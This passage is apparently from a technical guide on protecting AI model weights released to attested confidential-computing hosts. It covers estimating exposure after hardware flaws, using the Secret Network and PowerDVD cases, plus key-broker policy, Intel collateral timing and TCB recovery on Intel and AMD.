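| DDRop (September 2026) | On TDX, victim's memory in the default mode and forged measurement in both modes; weaker effect on AMD | Brief physical access, then software | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | None |
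| Relay attack on attested TLS (2026) | Secrets sent to another machine on the strength of a genuine report | The connection's temporary private key and a position on the network | Any, since the flaw is in the protocol | Attest after the handshake |

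## Estimating whether the weights were already copied

Once a model owner knows what a flaw lets an attacker take, it has to judge whether anyone has taken it. The owner can work out the exposure window, the period in which someone could have used the flaw to obtain the weights, and collect evidence about what happened then. That evidence may prove a theft, but it can't prove that there was none, so the owner rarely gets a definite answer.

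### When the exposure window opens and closes

The period in which the weights could have been copied starts on the day the owner first released the weight key to affected hardware, not on the day the flaw was disclosed. The flaw was in the processor all along, and someone else may have found it before the researchers did. If the flaw lets an attacker forge attestation reports, even the first recorded release is a doubtful starting point, because the machine that received the key may not be the one the report describes. In that case, it is safer to count from the day the broker began to accept that type of platform.

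The window closes when no affected machine can obtain the key and none still holds it. An owner can stop new releases fairly quickly by changing the broker's policy, but machines that already received the key may still have it in memory, or on disk as a sealed copy, encrypted under a second key that only the machine's processor can derive. Developers use sealed copies so that a machine can restart without attesting again. The host can't read a sealed copy, but it can keep both the copy and the unpatched processor and attack them later.

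The danger varies within the window as more people learn of the flaw. Until the researchers report it privately to the vendor, a thief has to find it independently. Between that report and publication, the researchers, the vendor and perhaps some of its partners know about it. After publication, often with working code, many more people can use it. An owner can reasonably worry most about the period after publication, but can't assume the earlier period was safe.

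### Secret Network's shared seed

The best documented case of a single long-lived secret leaking from a large group of attested machines comes from Secret Network, a blockchain that runs smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital assets) inside SGX enclaves to keep balances and messages private. Every node's enclave held the same 32-byte consensus seed, which had not changed since the network began. The keys to all users' messages and all contract data derived from that seed. It was comparable to a weight key that an owner gives to every host and never replaces.

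A new node received the seed much as a host receives a weight key, except that the existing nodes acted as the broker and both the attestation report and the encrypted seed went over the public blockchain. The new node's enclave decrypted the seed and saved a sealed copy. Operators who wanted to propose blocks had to put up a large deposit, but anyone whose machine passed attestation could run an ordinary node and get the seed.

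In August 2022, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022), in *ÆPIC Leak*, described a bug in most Intel processors of the 10th to 12th generations. Reading certain undefined registers of the interrupt controller returned leftover data from the processor's caches, including data from enclaves. The attack needs administrator rights, which anyone running a node on their own machine has. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website of the researchers who turned this bug on Secret Network, gives most of the dates:

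| Date | Event | Days from public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Private report to Intel | 247 before |
| 9 August 2022 | Public disclosure | 0 |
| 1 October 2022 | Researchers confirm that the bug affects Secret Network | 53 after |
| 4 October 2022 | Network freezes the registration of new nodes | 56 after |
| 2 November 2022 | Registration reopens for unaffected processors | 85 after |
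| 29 November 2022 | Intel's TCB recovery, for some platforms | 112 after |

The paper by Borrello and colleagues dates the private report to 8 December, which would make the first interval 244 days. Either way, Intel knew of the bug for about eight months before the public did, and the network then admitted affected machines for another eight weeks. The network could hardly have identified them by their attestation status, because Intel's attestation service still rated them as trusted during the grace period Intel allows hosts to install a fix. By the rule above, the window had opened even earlier, when the first affected processor joined the network.

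### How the researchers got the seed

van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, explain the extraction. Many in the network's community believed that ÆPIC Leak didn't concern them. The documentation required a server feature that none of the processors attacked in the original paper supported. The researchers looked for a processor that had the feature and might also have the bug, and bought an HPE server with an Intel Xeon E-2334. They registered it as a node by following the public instructions.

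Their server now had a sealed copy of the seed on its disk. They made the enclave unseal it and halted the enclave just after it had expanded its AES key into round keys, the values that AES uses at successive stages of encryption. The bug exposed only some of the bytes, but each round key is computed from the one before, so they could fill in the gaps and recover one complete round key. They didn't know which of ten it was, so they calculated the AES key that each possible position implied and tried all ten on the sealed file. The file's integrity check accepted only the right key.

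The team used the seed to decrypt one of its own transactions on the live network and a private image it had created there for the test. The same seed would have decrypted every user's balances and transfer history since the network began.

SGX.Fail divides such an attack into a preparation phase and an exploitation phase. In the first, the attacker buys an affected machine and registers it, which takes no expertise but had to happen before the freeze on 4 October. In the second, the attacker breaks the sealed copy offline, which takes skill but has no deadline and needs no contact with the network. Someone who registered a cheap PC in September 2022 could wait for better tools, or sell the machine to a person who already had them. Some honest operators had completed the preparation without meaning to, and any of them could later decide to attack.

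The freeze therefore did not affect sealed copies that already existed. In the November upgrade the network ejected the affected nodes and deleted their secrets, but software can delete only the copies it can find. Operators ordinarily made backups, and the first step in Secret Network's instructions for a later upgrade was to copy the folder of SGX secrets to another place. A host with a sealed weight key could have made a backup too, so an owner that cuts the host off after learning of a flaw may end only the preparation phase.

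### How many nodes, and whether anyone used them

The network's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. They could do this because each registration put an attestation report on the blockchain, where nobody can remove it unnoticed. Few model owners will have a comparable log.

Even so, SGX.Fail describes a way around it. An attacker could have an unaffected node that was already a member carry out the admission step locally, producing a copy of the seed for an affected machine. The affected machine still needed a valid attestation from Intel before 4 October, but the process left no record on the blockchain. The 4% therefore includes careless operators and thieves who followed the normal procedure, but not thieves who used this method to hide.

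In its own account, Secret Network (2022) put the share at under 5%. Only about 20 affected machines had joined since the bug became public, including the researchers' own, and the developers linked nearly all the others to known stakeholders who used similar hardware. They considered the offline route possible in theory but implausible in this case, and said they were confident that no data had leaked.

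This is useful evidence that a theft was unlikely, but it doesn't justify their confidence. The count of 20 starts at the public disclosure, so it leaves out earlier registrations. Knowing who runs a machine doesn't establish what that person did with it, or who will own it in five years. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that users should assume all transactions up to that point were no longer private. Their advice is better for anyone deciding how to act, though it isn't a finding that a malicious copy exists.

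The only certain breach is the researchers' own, because they chose to prove it. They signed a message with a private key derived from the live network's seed. Anyone can check the signature against the network's public key, so they must have had the seed at some point. They say they then disposed of the key material, but outsiders can't verify that. A thief who wanted to read other people's finances would have had no reason to publish any proof.

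### The new seed and the later breaches

Secret Network's developers announced in November 2022 that they were building a way to change the seed. They made the first change in version 1.7.1, before the Secret Network (2023) proposal for version 1.9 went to a vote in May 2023. Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* explains that data written before the upgrade stayed encrypted under the original seed. Nodes still needed that seed to read the older data, so each newly registered node received both seeds.

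The change was worth making because it protected new data from anyone who had only the old seed. It couldn't protect old data from someone with a copy of that seed, and the same limit applies to weight keys. The network also kept sending the original seed to new machines, so a future flaw in any of them could expose it again.

Secret Network reacted faster the next time. In August 2023, after the disclosure of Downfall, another leak in Intel processors, it froze registration and scheduled an upgrade within the same month. According to the proposal, the upgrade would admit only patched machines without waiting for Intel's enforcement date of 19 September.

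Patching couldn't help against the interposer attacks of 2025. The WireTap researchers forged an attestation on Secret Network's testnet, a separate network for trials, and got it to accept a false enclave. Secret Network said the researchers had assured it that they took nothing from the live network. By then, its developers had suspended new registrations, restricted the network to a list of trusted nodes and changed the seed again. They had no evidence that anyone else had found the technique, and described the seed change as a precaution. The precaution was sensible because a passive attack such as WireTap may leave no trace.

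TEE.fail then broke the network's secrecy in a different way. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster* that the private key they took from a running node gave them the network's master key. They probably didn't need a new delivery of the seed, because existing nodes had already sent it encrypted to keys of this kind, and anyone can download those packages from the blockchain. A host can likewise record the package in which a broker delivers the key to a model's weights. If the TEE doesn't erase the matching private key after use, someone who later extracts it could decrypt the recording.

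Secret Network's *Secret Labs Response to TEE.fail DDR5 Vulnerability* states that no data were at risk and that operators needed to do nothing. It cites the earlier measures and says physical access is effectively impossible in a certified data centre. That argument is fair for attacks by outsiders, but weaker for attacks by a trusted operator who keeps a server at home or in an office. The forum notice *An on-chain proposal was submitted to upgrade Secret Network to version 1.23.2* says the network has since reopened registration to nodes approved by a vote of its members and to machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

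### Evidence an owner can gather

An owner can start with the broker's logs, which should give the time of each release, the report that justified it and the model concerned. The owner can compare these with its contracts and look for releases that don't match any known deployment. If it has stored the full reports and not just the word "passed", it can also check them again under the vendor's newer verification collateral. Reports from Secret Network's affected nodes passed in September 2022 and would have failed by the following spring. The logs don't show what happened after a release, though, because a host that reads the virtual machine's memory or breaks a sealed copy doesn't need to contact the broker again.

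Firmware versions help to rule machines out. If a machine already had the fix when it first received the key, its host probably couldn't have exploited the flaw. But owners may need the vendor's help to interpret the attestation reports. Secret Network's reports contained a group number that indicated the processor type and microcode version, and Intel didn't publish what the numbers meant, so the developers had to work with Intel to find out which ones to block. Firmware versions don't help with TEE.fail and DDRop, which have no fix.

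Owners would also like to know which chips requested the key. Intel's older attestation scheme, which Secret Network used in 2022, can deliberately hide this. Its group signatures let a verifier confirm that a genuine processor signed a report, but not which one. Under the newer scheme each platform has its own certified key, so an owner can sort its releases by platform. If one platform appears to request the weight key from two cities on the same afternoon, someone has probably extracted the platform's certified key. But a careful thief would make only one request, at a time when the real machine could plausibly have restarted, and the log would look normal.

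The host controls most of the remaining evidence. Outbound traffic records could reveal a large transfer, but under NVIDIA's architecture the owner has to ask the host for them, and a dishonest host could edit them first. System logs on the machine have the same weakness, and may not record the attack at all. The discoverers of ÆPIC Leak said that they had no data on whether anyone had exploited it, and that an attack might leave no trace in ordinary log files.

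Inspecting the machine might reveal an interposer, solder marks or a broken seal. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and DDRop is similarly quick to set up. A host expecting inspectors can remove the attack device before they arrive. Inspection is more useful if the owner sealed the machine before delivery and a third party has kept it on camera since. It has almost no value against a software attack.

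Location is rougher evidence than any of these, but it may be more informative. SGX.Fail concludes that people who only rented cloud machines couldn't have mounted the ÆPIC attack on Secret Network, while the cloud provider's administrators plausibly could. An owner can similarly sort its hosts by who had the necessary access, and look most closely at those whose administrator would also be the suspect.

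### A worked example

Take an invented owner whose model has a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each. It has released the weight key to 20 hosts with affected hardware. If a host somehow obtained the plaintext weights and sent them out over a network, the transfer would take:

```
size:             10^12 parameters × 8 bits = 8 × 10^12 bits = 1 TB
at 10 Gbit/s:     8 × 10^12 / 10^10 =    800 s ≈ 13 minutes
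at 100 Mbit/s:    8 × 10^12 / 10^8  = 80,000 s ≈ 22 hours
```

A monitor that samples traffic once an hour might catch a slow transfer but could easily miss a fast one. A host that wants the weights for itself can write them to its own disk without using an external link, so even complete traffic records would not show the copy.

Stealing the key to the weights is even faster. Borrello and colleagues measured a leak rate of 334.8 bytes per second for ÆPIC Leak. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 95 years, while leaking a 32-byte key would take about a tenth of a second. ÆPIC Leak doesn't apply to the confidential virtual machines that serve large models today, but an equally slow leak would be enough to steal a weight key from one.

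The owner can still put rough numbers on its suspicion. Say it believes there is a 1% chance, for each host, that someone there used the flaw. If the hosts acted independently, the chance of at least one copy is:

```
1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%
```

The owner now goes through all the evidence and finds nothing suspicious. How much this should reassure it depends on *d*, the chance that a theft would have left a trace the owner could see:

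```
chance of a copy, given no trace = 0.18 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.18 × d)
```

The chance of a copy falls to about 2% if *d* is 90%, falls to about 10% if *d* is 50%, and stays at 18% if *d* is zero. The 1% is a guess, and real hosts aren't independent, since several may use the same contractor or read the same published exploit. The formula is useful mainly because the owner has to state a value for *d* to use it. For a transfer of a terabyte out of a well-monitored data centre, *d* might be high. For 32 bytes read from memory by the host's own administrator, it is probably close to zero, so clean logs should hardly change the owner's estimate.

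## Stopping further releases while hosts are unpatched

An owner can rarely tell whether someone has already copied the weights, but it can stop sending the weight key to machines that have the flaw. It does this by changing the key broker's policy, which takes minutes. Hosts may need weeks to install a fix, and until they do, the owner has to decide which machines it will still accept.

### What the verifier learns about a platform

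Intel's attestation reports carry security version numbers, counters that rise when a component gets a security fix. The verifier compares them with Intel's verification collateral and returns a status. Intel's *Platform TCB* defines six:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the latest fixes and no known advisory applies |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform has the latest fixes, but the program inside the TEE needs its own defence against a known flaw |
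| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform has the latest fixes, but a hardware setting leaves a known flaw open |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | The setting and the program both need attention |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks fixes from the latest TCB recovery |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks fixes and has an unsafe setting |

The collateral also includes lists of revoked certificates, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*. A verifier should refuse any platform whose certificate is listed, even if the platform is patched. Once a product reaches the end of its servicing life, Intel stops checking it for new flaws, and the newest collateral no longer gives it any positive status, so it eventually fails verification too.

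The statuses between "UpToDate" and "OutOfDate" need some interpretation. For several older flaws, Intel returns "ConfigurationNeeded" if the host has left on hyper-threading, which runs two threads on one processor core. The host can turn it off. "SWHardeningNeeded" is harder to judge because Intel doesn't know whether the program inside the TEE contains the required defence. The model owner knows because it built the program. If the defence is missing, the owner can add it, approve the new measurement and withdraw approval of the old one.

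Whoever verifies the attestation report decides which statuses are acceptable. Under Intel's older attestation scheme, Intel's service checked every report against a single policy. Under the current scheme, the owner of the weights can run the verifier and set the rules, or pay someone else to do so. The host shouldn't set the rules for releasing weights, because it wants the service to continue and the owner is trying to keep the weights hidden from it.

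Accepting only "UpToDate" may look like the obvious rule, but Intel expects many customers to relax it, since a cloud provider needs time to patch all its machines after each recovery. One of Intel's sample policies accepts an out-of-date platform for seven months. The seven months run from the date of the platform's patch level, not from the disclosure of the flaw, so the real allowance depends on how far apart two recoveries happen to fall:

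```
patch level of 13 May 2025    + 7 months = 13 December 2025
next disclosure, 12 August 2025          → about 4 months of exposure

patch level of 12 August 2025 + 7 months = 12 March 2026
next disclosure, 10 February 2026        → about 1 month of exposure
```

An owner that wants to tolerate a known flaw for a fixed time should count from the disclosure.

### Early and standard collateral

Intel can have several validly signed versions of its collateral in force at once. It publishes new collateral as "early" on the day a flaw is disclosed and releases the same collateral as "standard" 12 months later. A request that names neither version gets the standard one, according to Scott_R_Intel's post on the company's forum, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. An owner that never changed this default could therefore treat an unpatched machine as up to date for a year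 after its flaw became public.

The gap used to be much shorter. Downfall, which leaks data from processor registers that encryption software commonly uses, became public on 8 August 2023 after an embargo of nearly twelve months. Intel made the new collateral available that day to anyone who asked for the early version, and enforced it for everyone else six weeks later. This was a clear improvement on the ÆPIC Leak recovery of 2022, which, SGX.Fail notes, Intel had first planned to enforce seven months after disclosure, on 7 March 2023. But developers who fetched the Downfall data noticed that they could receive either the new record or the old, insecure one, depending on how they capitalized the processor's identifier.

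Since then, Intel has lengthened the default delay. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, gives the figures for 2024, and Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives the later dates:

| Recovery | Disclosure and early collateral | Standard collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Downfall | 8 August 2023 | 19 September 2023 |
| March 2024 | 12 March 2024 | Up to 6 months later |
| November 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 12 months later |
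| Number 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| Number 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| Number 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In October 2026, a verifier on the default setting therefore applies the August 2025 recovery. It can report "UpToDate" for a machine that lacks the February 2026 TDX fixes, some of which address high-severity flaws.

Asking for the early version isn't enough on its own, because the host may supply the collateral. Beekman, who works for Fortanix, explains that a verifier relying only on Intel's signature couldn't tell the valid versions apart. A host could leave its machines unpatched for 12 months and present old collateral without the owner noticing. Fortanix reported this to Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers for its recoveries. A verifier can now require collateral with a minimum number, such as 21.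 Fortanix sells software that makes this check, but the problem was real, and other verifiers need the check too.

Caches add a smaller delay. Intel requires production systems to keep a local copy of the collateral instead of fetching it from Intel's servers each time, and a copy stays valid for 30 days. A broker that refreshed its copy the day before a disclosure could keep using it for most of a month.

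Intel's services also differ in their defaults. Its Trust Authority, a verification service for customers who don't want to run their own, applies each new recovery immediately. An owner that buys verification from any provider should ask which collateral the service uses and how quickly the service updates it.

Even early collateral can come later than the fix. In August 2026, Intel released microcode (the processor's own low-level code) for a flaw in Xeon 6 processors while the matching TCB recovery was still planned. Until the collateral is updated, an owner has to take the fixed version from the advisory and set it as a minimum by hand. This works only if the update changes a version number that the attestation report contains.

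Some operators patch flaws before they are made public. Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, says in its *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) that it had patched all its affected systems against two flaws before Intel disclosed them that day. Flashbots reports running version 1.5.25 of the TDX module, but another advisory that Intel (2026) published the same day lists versions up to 1.5.28 as affected by flaws that could expose confidential data. Flashbots doesn't mention that advisory and may have judged it irrelevant to its systems. A model owner that gets a similar assurance from a host should still check the host's version number against every advisory.

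TEE.fail and DDRop have no fix to enforce, so waiting for new collateral is pointless. The firmware fix for Fabricked on AMD was available at disclosure, so an owner could have required it from the first day.

### How slowly fixes reach the machines

Many processor fixes reach a machine only through its motherboard firmware, the BIOS, which the machine's manufacturer has to test and release. Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long this takes. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, HP, Lenovo, MSI and Gigabyte, and searched them for microcode that fixed six SGX flaws disclosed between 2018 and 2020. Of roughly 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 were the first to fix one of these flaws on a particular product.

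The median delay after disclosure was 25 days at HP, 125 days at Lenovo and 52 days at the median manufacturer. The true delay was probably longer, because the researchers left out products that never got a fix and could measure only when an update appeared, not when anyone installed it. They contrast this with ordinary software, where an earlier study found that developers had fixed 78.8% of flaws by the day of disclosure.

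The operating system could often load the new microcode sooner, but this didn't restore the attestation status under Intel's older scheme, so a protected machine could still look out of date. Newer servers can avoid some of the wait. The February 2026 recovery required only a new TDX module, which some hosts can load without a restart. The August 2025 recovery required new BIOS versions for most TDX servers, so the survey is a better guide to delays of that kind. However, it covers desktop boards as well as servers, and a well-run data centre should have shorter delays than its median.

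### Freeze, allow-list, early collateral or grace period

In a full freeze, the owner refuses every request for the weight key. This is the only option the owner has before it understands the flaw. SGX.Fail suggests that Secret Network could freeze admissions automatically after any public disclosure. The network actually froze them eight weeks after a disclosure. A minor or exaggerated report would sometimes trigger an automatic freeze, but a few hours without new releases would do little harm because services that already have the key keep running.

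A long freeze is more disruptive than a short one, because any service that restarts during it stays down. Installing a fix often means restarting the machine, after which the host needs the key again. If the broker refuses all hosts, those that patch promptly can therefore lose their service while those that delay keep it. The owner should resume releases to patched machines as soon as it can identify them.

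An allow-list lets the broker keep serving processors that don't have the flaw. This worked for Secret Network because ÆPIC Leak affected only some generations. It would have been little help to a model owner in February 2026, because every TDX processor in Intel's recovery table needed the new module. For August 2025, the same table marks only one group of TDX servers as unaffected, a variant of Xeon 6 for embedded use. An owner with both Intel and AMD hosts is more likely to be able to keep part of its service running.

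Early collateral lets the broker refuse unpatched machines from the day of disclosure and readmit each one when its report shows the fix. It also exposes the owner to Intel's mistakes and the manufacturers' delays. Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* acknowledges that the early collateral of May 2025 wrongly required a BIOS update on some processors for which microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel scheduled a correction for 8 August for three server and desktop families, so for almost three months a strict verifier could have refused machines that already had the protection.

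During a grace period, out-of-date machines still pass attestation. Intel introduced one in its older scheme because attesting machines were anonymous and a sudden change of status could have cut off many users who hadn't had time to patch. In the current scheme, the owner can create one by delaying updates to its cached collateral, usually for up to 30 days, or by writing a longer allowance into its verifier's policy. Intel's library can also be configured to accept expired collateral.

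A grace period is riskier than its length suggests, because it comes just after disclosure, when the danger is greatest, and a dishonest host can use it to delay the fix. The broker can't tell that host from an honest one with a slow supplier. Any grace period for new releases is hard to justify when a flaw lets a host read memory or obtain a false report. Intel's original reason for allowing one is also weaker here, since a model owner with twenty business customers knows who they are and can call them.

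A grace period makes more sense for lesser flaws, such as those that only let someone crash the service. The status "OutOfDate" doesn't distinguish these from dangerous flaws. An owner could base a policy on the list of advisories that the verifier returns with the status, but Intel warned that, for recoveries in 2024 and 2025, its verification library could omit some TDX advisories even though the status and date were correct. A rule that blocks one dangerous advisory would let a machine through if the library omitted that advisory, so requiring a minimum date for the patch level is safer.

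Verifiers also need patches. Version 1.24 of Intel's attestation software, from late 2025, fixed the incomplete list but had a flaw that Intel rates 8.9 out of 10 for severity and fixed in version 1.25. Intel (2026) disclosed another flaw in August. The verification library could return too little detail for customers to check a platform's security.

### PowerDVD's choice

CyberLink, the maker of PowerDVD, faced this choice with a much larger group of users. PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. It kept the discs' decryption keys in an SGX enclave, because the film industry didn't want the PC's owner to have them. CyberLink's server checked an attestation report before sending the keys, much as a broker does before sending a weight key.

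CyberLink accepted machines whose status was out of date because its customers were ordinary people who wanted to watch films, and few of them would update a BIOS to do so. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation keys from an unpatched Intel Skylake laptop processor using Foreshadow, an attack that had been public since August 2018.

They then wrote their own version of the enclave that signs Intel's attestation reports. It put the measurement of CyberLink's enclave in the report regardless of what was running. They copied CyberLink's key-downloading code out of SGX, ran it as an ordinary program and contacted the server. The server had no way to distinguish the imitation from the real enclave, so it sent the keys. With the keys, they played an unmodified disc in VLC, a free video player, on a Linux machine without SGX support.

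CyberLink's server could have stopped this attack by rejecting reports marked out of date. Under Intel's scheme, the keys from an unpatched machine could produce only such reports. The researchers expected the company to keep accepting them, because rejecting them would lose it customers. They recommended dividing users into small groups with different keys, so that CyberLink could revoke a leaked key without cutting off everyone.

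CyberLink had understandable business reasons for its decision, but it gave up most of the protection it had chosen SGX to provide. A model owner has less excuse to do the same, because its hosts are organisations with paid administrators, and it can require them by contract to patch. It also has more to lose than a film studio, which can use new keys for its next disc, because a stolen model remains usable.

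### What a freeze doesn't reach

Freezing the broker does not affect a machine that already has the key. The owner can send its own software a command to erase the key and stop, but the host controls the network and can block it. In practice the owner has to ask the host to shut the service down. An honest host will probably comply, but a shutdown does not undo any copying of the weights that a dishonest host may already have done.

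Sealed copies also remain after releases stop. Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to plan how to remove secrets from machines that were trusted when they received those secrets.

The forged reports in TEE.fail pass as up to date, so checking against early collateral does not catch them, but stopping all releases still works. The broker can limit the damage by accepting only listed machines, which makes a key extracted from any other server useless.

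The list doesn't help if someone extracted a listed machine's key before the host installed the machine. Elod raises this possibility in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum. An attacker could extract a processor's key months before the processor is sold second-hand, then use the key later. Locking the server room afterwards prevents only new extractions. An owner would need to know where each processor had been since it left the factory.

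### What to do on day one

1. Pause all releases at the broker, including those for automatic restarts, and record the time. If the key management system is on the customer's premises, as in NVIDIA's architecture, confirm that the pause has taken effect there.

2. Save the broker's logs, the full attestation reports and the collateral that the verifier was using. Do this before anyone updates the software or the cache.

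3. Establish what the flaw lets a host do and whether a fix exists. If the vendor has no fix and a host can obtain false reports, keep the broker closed except to machines in physical custody that the owner trusts.

4. Update the verifier, then fetch the early collateral directly from Intel, not from the host or an old cache. Check its recovery number and date. For AMD hosts, set the fixed firmware version as the minimum.

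5. Check the saved reports again under the new rules. This gives a first list of machines that had the flaw when they received the key, although a forged report may hide others.

6. Contact the hosts on that list, beginning with those whose own administrators could have carried out the attack. Ask them to stop the model, delete sealed copies and backups, and install the fix. Record their answers as statements by the host, not as proof.

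7. Reopen the broker to listed machines that send a new report showing the fixed version. Don't reuse an approval from before the disclosure.

8. If an unpatched machine must have the key, have a named person at the model owner approve the exception in writing. Limit it to one model and one machine, and set an expiry date counted from the disclosure.

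## Recovering the trusted computing base

A host that the broker has rejected can regain access through TCB recovery. The vendor fixes the flawed component, the host installs the fix, and verifiers start refusing machines that lack it. Installing the fix isn't enough, because a machine can run the corrected code while its attestation reports still carry the old version number.

### The steps on an Intel machine

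1. Intel releases a new version of the component with a higher security version number. The component may be microcode, the TDX module or another signed part of the platform. According to Scott_R_Intel, the processor compares the numbers when it loads microcode and rejects a lower one, which keeps a host from quietly returning to the flawed version while the machine runs.

2. The host installs the new version and restarts the machine if the component requires it.

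3. The processor raises the version number in its reports. If the host updates SGX microcode without restarting, it has to empty the protected memory before this can happen.

4. If the update changed a version that the platform's provisioning certification key (PCK) depends on, the platform derives a new PCK. The host then fetches Intel's certificate for it, which is available from the day of disclosure.

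5. The verifier fetches the early collateral.

6. The machine attests again with a new nonce, and the broker judges it by this report alone.

Intel's recovery table shows that step 2 disrupts a service more for some components than for others. Both warm and cold resets restart the machine, but only a cold reset cuts the power.

| Component | How the host updates it |
|---|---|
| TDX module | While the machine runs, if the hypervisor supports this; otherwise with a warm reset |
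| Microcode that can take effect at run time | From the operating system, after closing all enclaves in the case of SGX; otherwise with a warm reset |
| Microcode that only the BIOS can load | With a new BIOS from the machine's manufacturer |
| Authenticated code module, a signed program that the processor runs during start-up | With a new BIOS and a cold reset |
| One of Intel's own SGX enclaves | By reloading the enclave, with no reset |

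One recovery can require several of these updates. In August 2025, mainstream Xeon 6 servers with performance cores needed both a new BIOS and a new TDX module, so installing only the module did not complete the recovery. For the February 2026 recovery, the minimum module version is 1.5.24 on 4th and 5th Generation Xeon, 1.5.25 on Xeon 6 with efficiency cores, and 2.0.14 on Xeon 6 with performance cores.

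### Updating without a restart

SGX used to need a full restart before a report could show new microcode. In a white paper on run-time updates, Intel (2021) explains that the processor records the microcode version when software first uses SGX after start-up, and its reports repeat that record. Loading new microcode can fix a flaw at once, but it doesn't change the record. Intel designed it this way because an enclave that ran under the old microcode may already have lost its secrets, or may rely on keys from that time. The report therefore shows the oldest microcode under which any enclave has run since the machine started.

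Newer processors have an instruction, EUPDATESVN, that updates the recorded microcode version on a running machine. The system software first loads the new microcode on every core, stops all enclaves, blocks new use of SGX and marks every page of protected memory as unused. It then runs the instruction, which checks that the protected memory is empty, generates a new key for enclave pages moved to ordinary memory, and records the new version. If any page is still in use, the instruction fails and attestation reports keep showing the old version.

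The instruction can also succeed but return a code meaning there was nothing to update. An operator's script should check for that code, because it may mean that someone loaded the wrong microcode. Some microcode takes full effect only when the BIOS loads it, so machines that need it have to be reset anyway.

Intel's procedure for updating the TDX module is less disruptive, because a host with a suitable hypervisor can replace the module while confidential virtual machines keep running. But Intel's reasoning about old enclaves also applies here. If a host used a flaw in the old module to read a virtual machine's memory or alter its settings, replacing the module doesn't undo that. A model owner should therefore ask for a new confidential virtual machine after the update, even if the host can keep the old one running.

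### Keys that depend on the version

Intel derives keys from the firmware's security version so that flawed firmware can't sign a report claiming a newer version. *TEE*, a talk by an Intel engineer (Anati, 2016), explains that each new security version produces new sealing keys, which encrypt data on the host's disk, and new provisioning keys, which prove the platform's identity to Intel. Firmware can obtain the sealing keys for older versions but not for newer ones.

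A chain of hashes has this property. In a simplified design with room for ten versions, where H is a one-way function:

```
K10 = H(chip secret)
K9  = H(K10)
K8  = H(K9)
K7  = H(K8)
```

The hardware gives version 8 of the firmware the key K8. The firmware can hash K8 once to get K7 and read data that version 7 sealed. To get K9, it would have to find an input whose hash is K8, which nobody can do in practice if the hash function H is sound. Intel's actual derivation also mixes in other values, such as the identity of the enclave that asks for a key.

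Access to older keys lets a machine keep its data through an update. An Intel moderator said on the company's forum that a program doesn't have to fetch the old key itself after a recovery if it uses Intel's standard sealing functions, because the sealed file contains the information needed to open it.

All this holds only if the flawed firmware never had access to the chip secret or to a key for a later version. Suppose an attacker uses a flaw at version 8 to extract K8. Even years after the update, they can open everything the enclave sealed at version 8 or earlier, but nothing it seals at version 9. If the flaw exposes the chip secret, the attacker can compute K10 and, from it, every other key, including keys for versions that Intel hasn't released yet.

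Patching doesn't protect a copy of the weight key that was sealed before the update. The patched machine can still read that copy, and so can anyone who holds the old sealing key. The owner's software can reseal the key at the new version and delete the old file, but it can't delete the host's backups. If the weight key may have leaked, resealing it does little, and the owner has to replace it.

### New certificates for the same machine

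Intel's (2018) specification for these certificates defines the PCK as unique to a platform and to the versions of its hardware and of the enclave that holds the key. When one of those versions changes, the platform has a different PCK and needs a different certificate. The certificate lists sixteen component versions, the enclave's version, and a platform identifier that doesn't change with updates. Before readmitting a machine, an owner can use this identifier to check that it is the one previously shut out.

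Intel can certify a new key without physical access to the machine because it already has the secret used to derive that key. *Key Derivation*, a technical guide to SGX, says that Intel generates a root provisioning key for each processor, writes it into the chip's fuses and keeps a copy. Intel can use that copy to derive the same provisioning keys as the processor. It has no copy of the root sealing key, which originates inside the chip. Servers with several processors instead register with Intel's service and send it their provisioning keys, which Intel stores.

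A missing certificate can make a patched machine look unpatched. When Intel corrected its overly strict collateral for the May 2025 recovery, it told infrastructure providers to obtain new PCK certificates, even if their machines already had the right microcode. An owner that sees an unexpected "OutOfDate" should ask the host about its certificates before concluding that the machine is unpatched.

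### AMD and the Fabricked fixes

AMD's processors sign attestation reports with a versioned chip endorsement key. The processor derives this key from a secret in the chip and the firmware versions listed in the report, and AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and versions. As on Intel, old firmware can't derive the key for a newer version. The host can configure the processor to report an older version than it runs, which is useful while a provider updates many machines. Until the host changes that setting, a patched machine can fail a policy that requires the newer version.

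Recovery from Fabricked, the software attack on AMD's memory routing, starts with a BIOS update that gives the host new firmware for the security co-processor. After a restart, the co-processor should no longer leave the routing rules open while it sets up its table of page owners. The owner then raises its minimum version, and the machine attests again.

A dishonest host could keep the old firmware and try to meet the new minimum by falsifying the firmware version in a report, as Fabricked lets it falsify the measurement. The versioned key should prevent this, because the old firmware can sign only with keys for its own version and earlier ones, and the signature wouldn't match AMD's certificate for the fixed version. Schlüter and colleagues demonstrated false measurements and debug mode, but not extraction of the chip secret, so the condition for safe derivation appears to hold.

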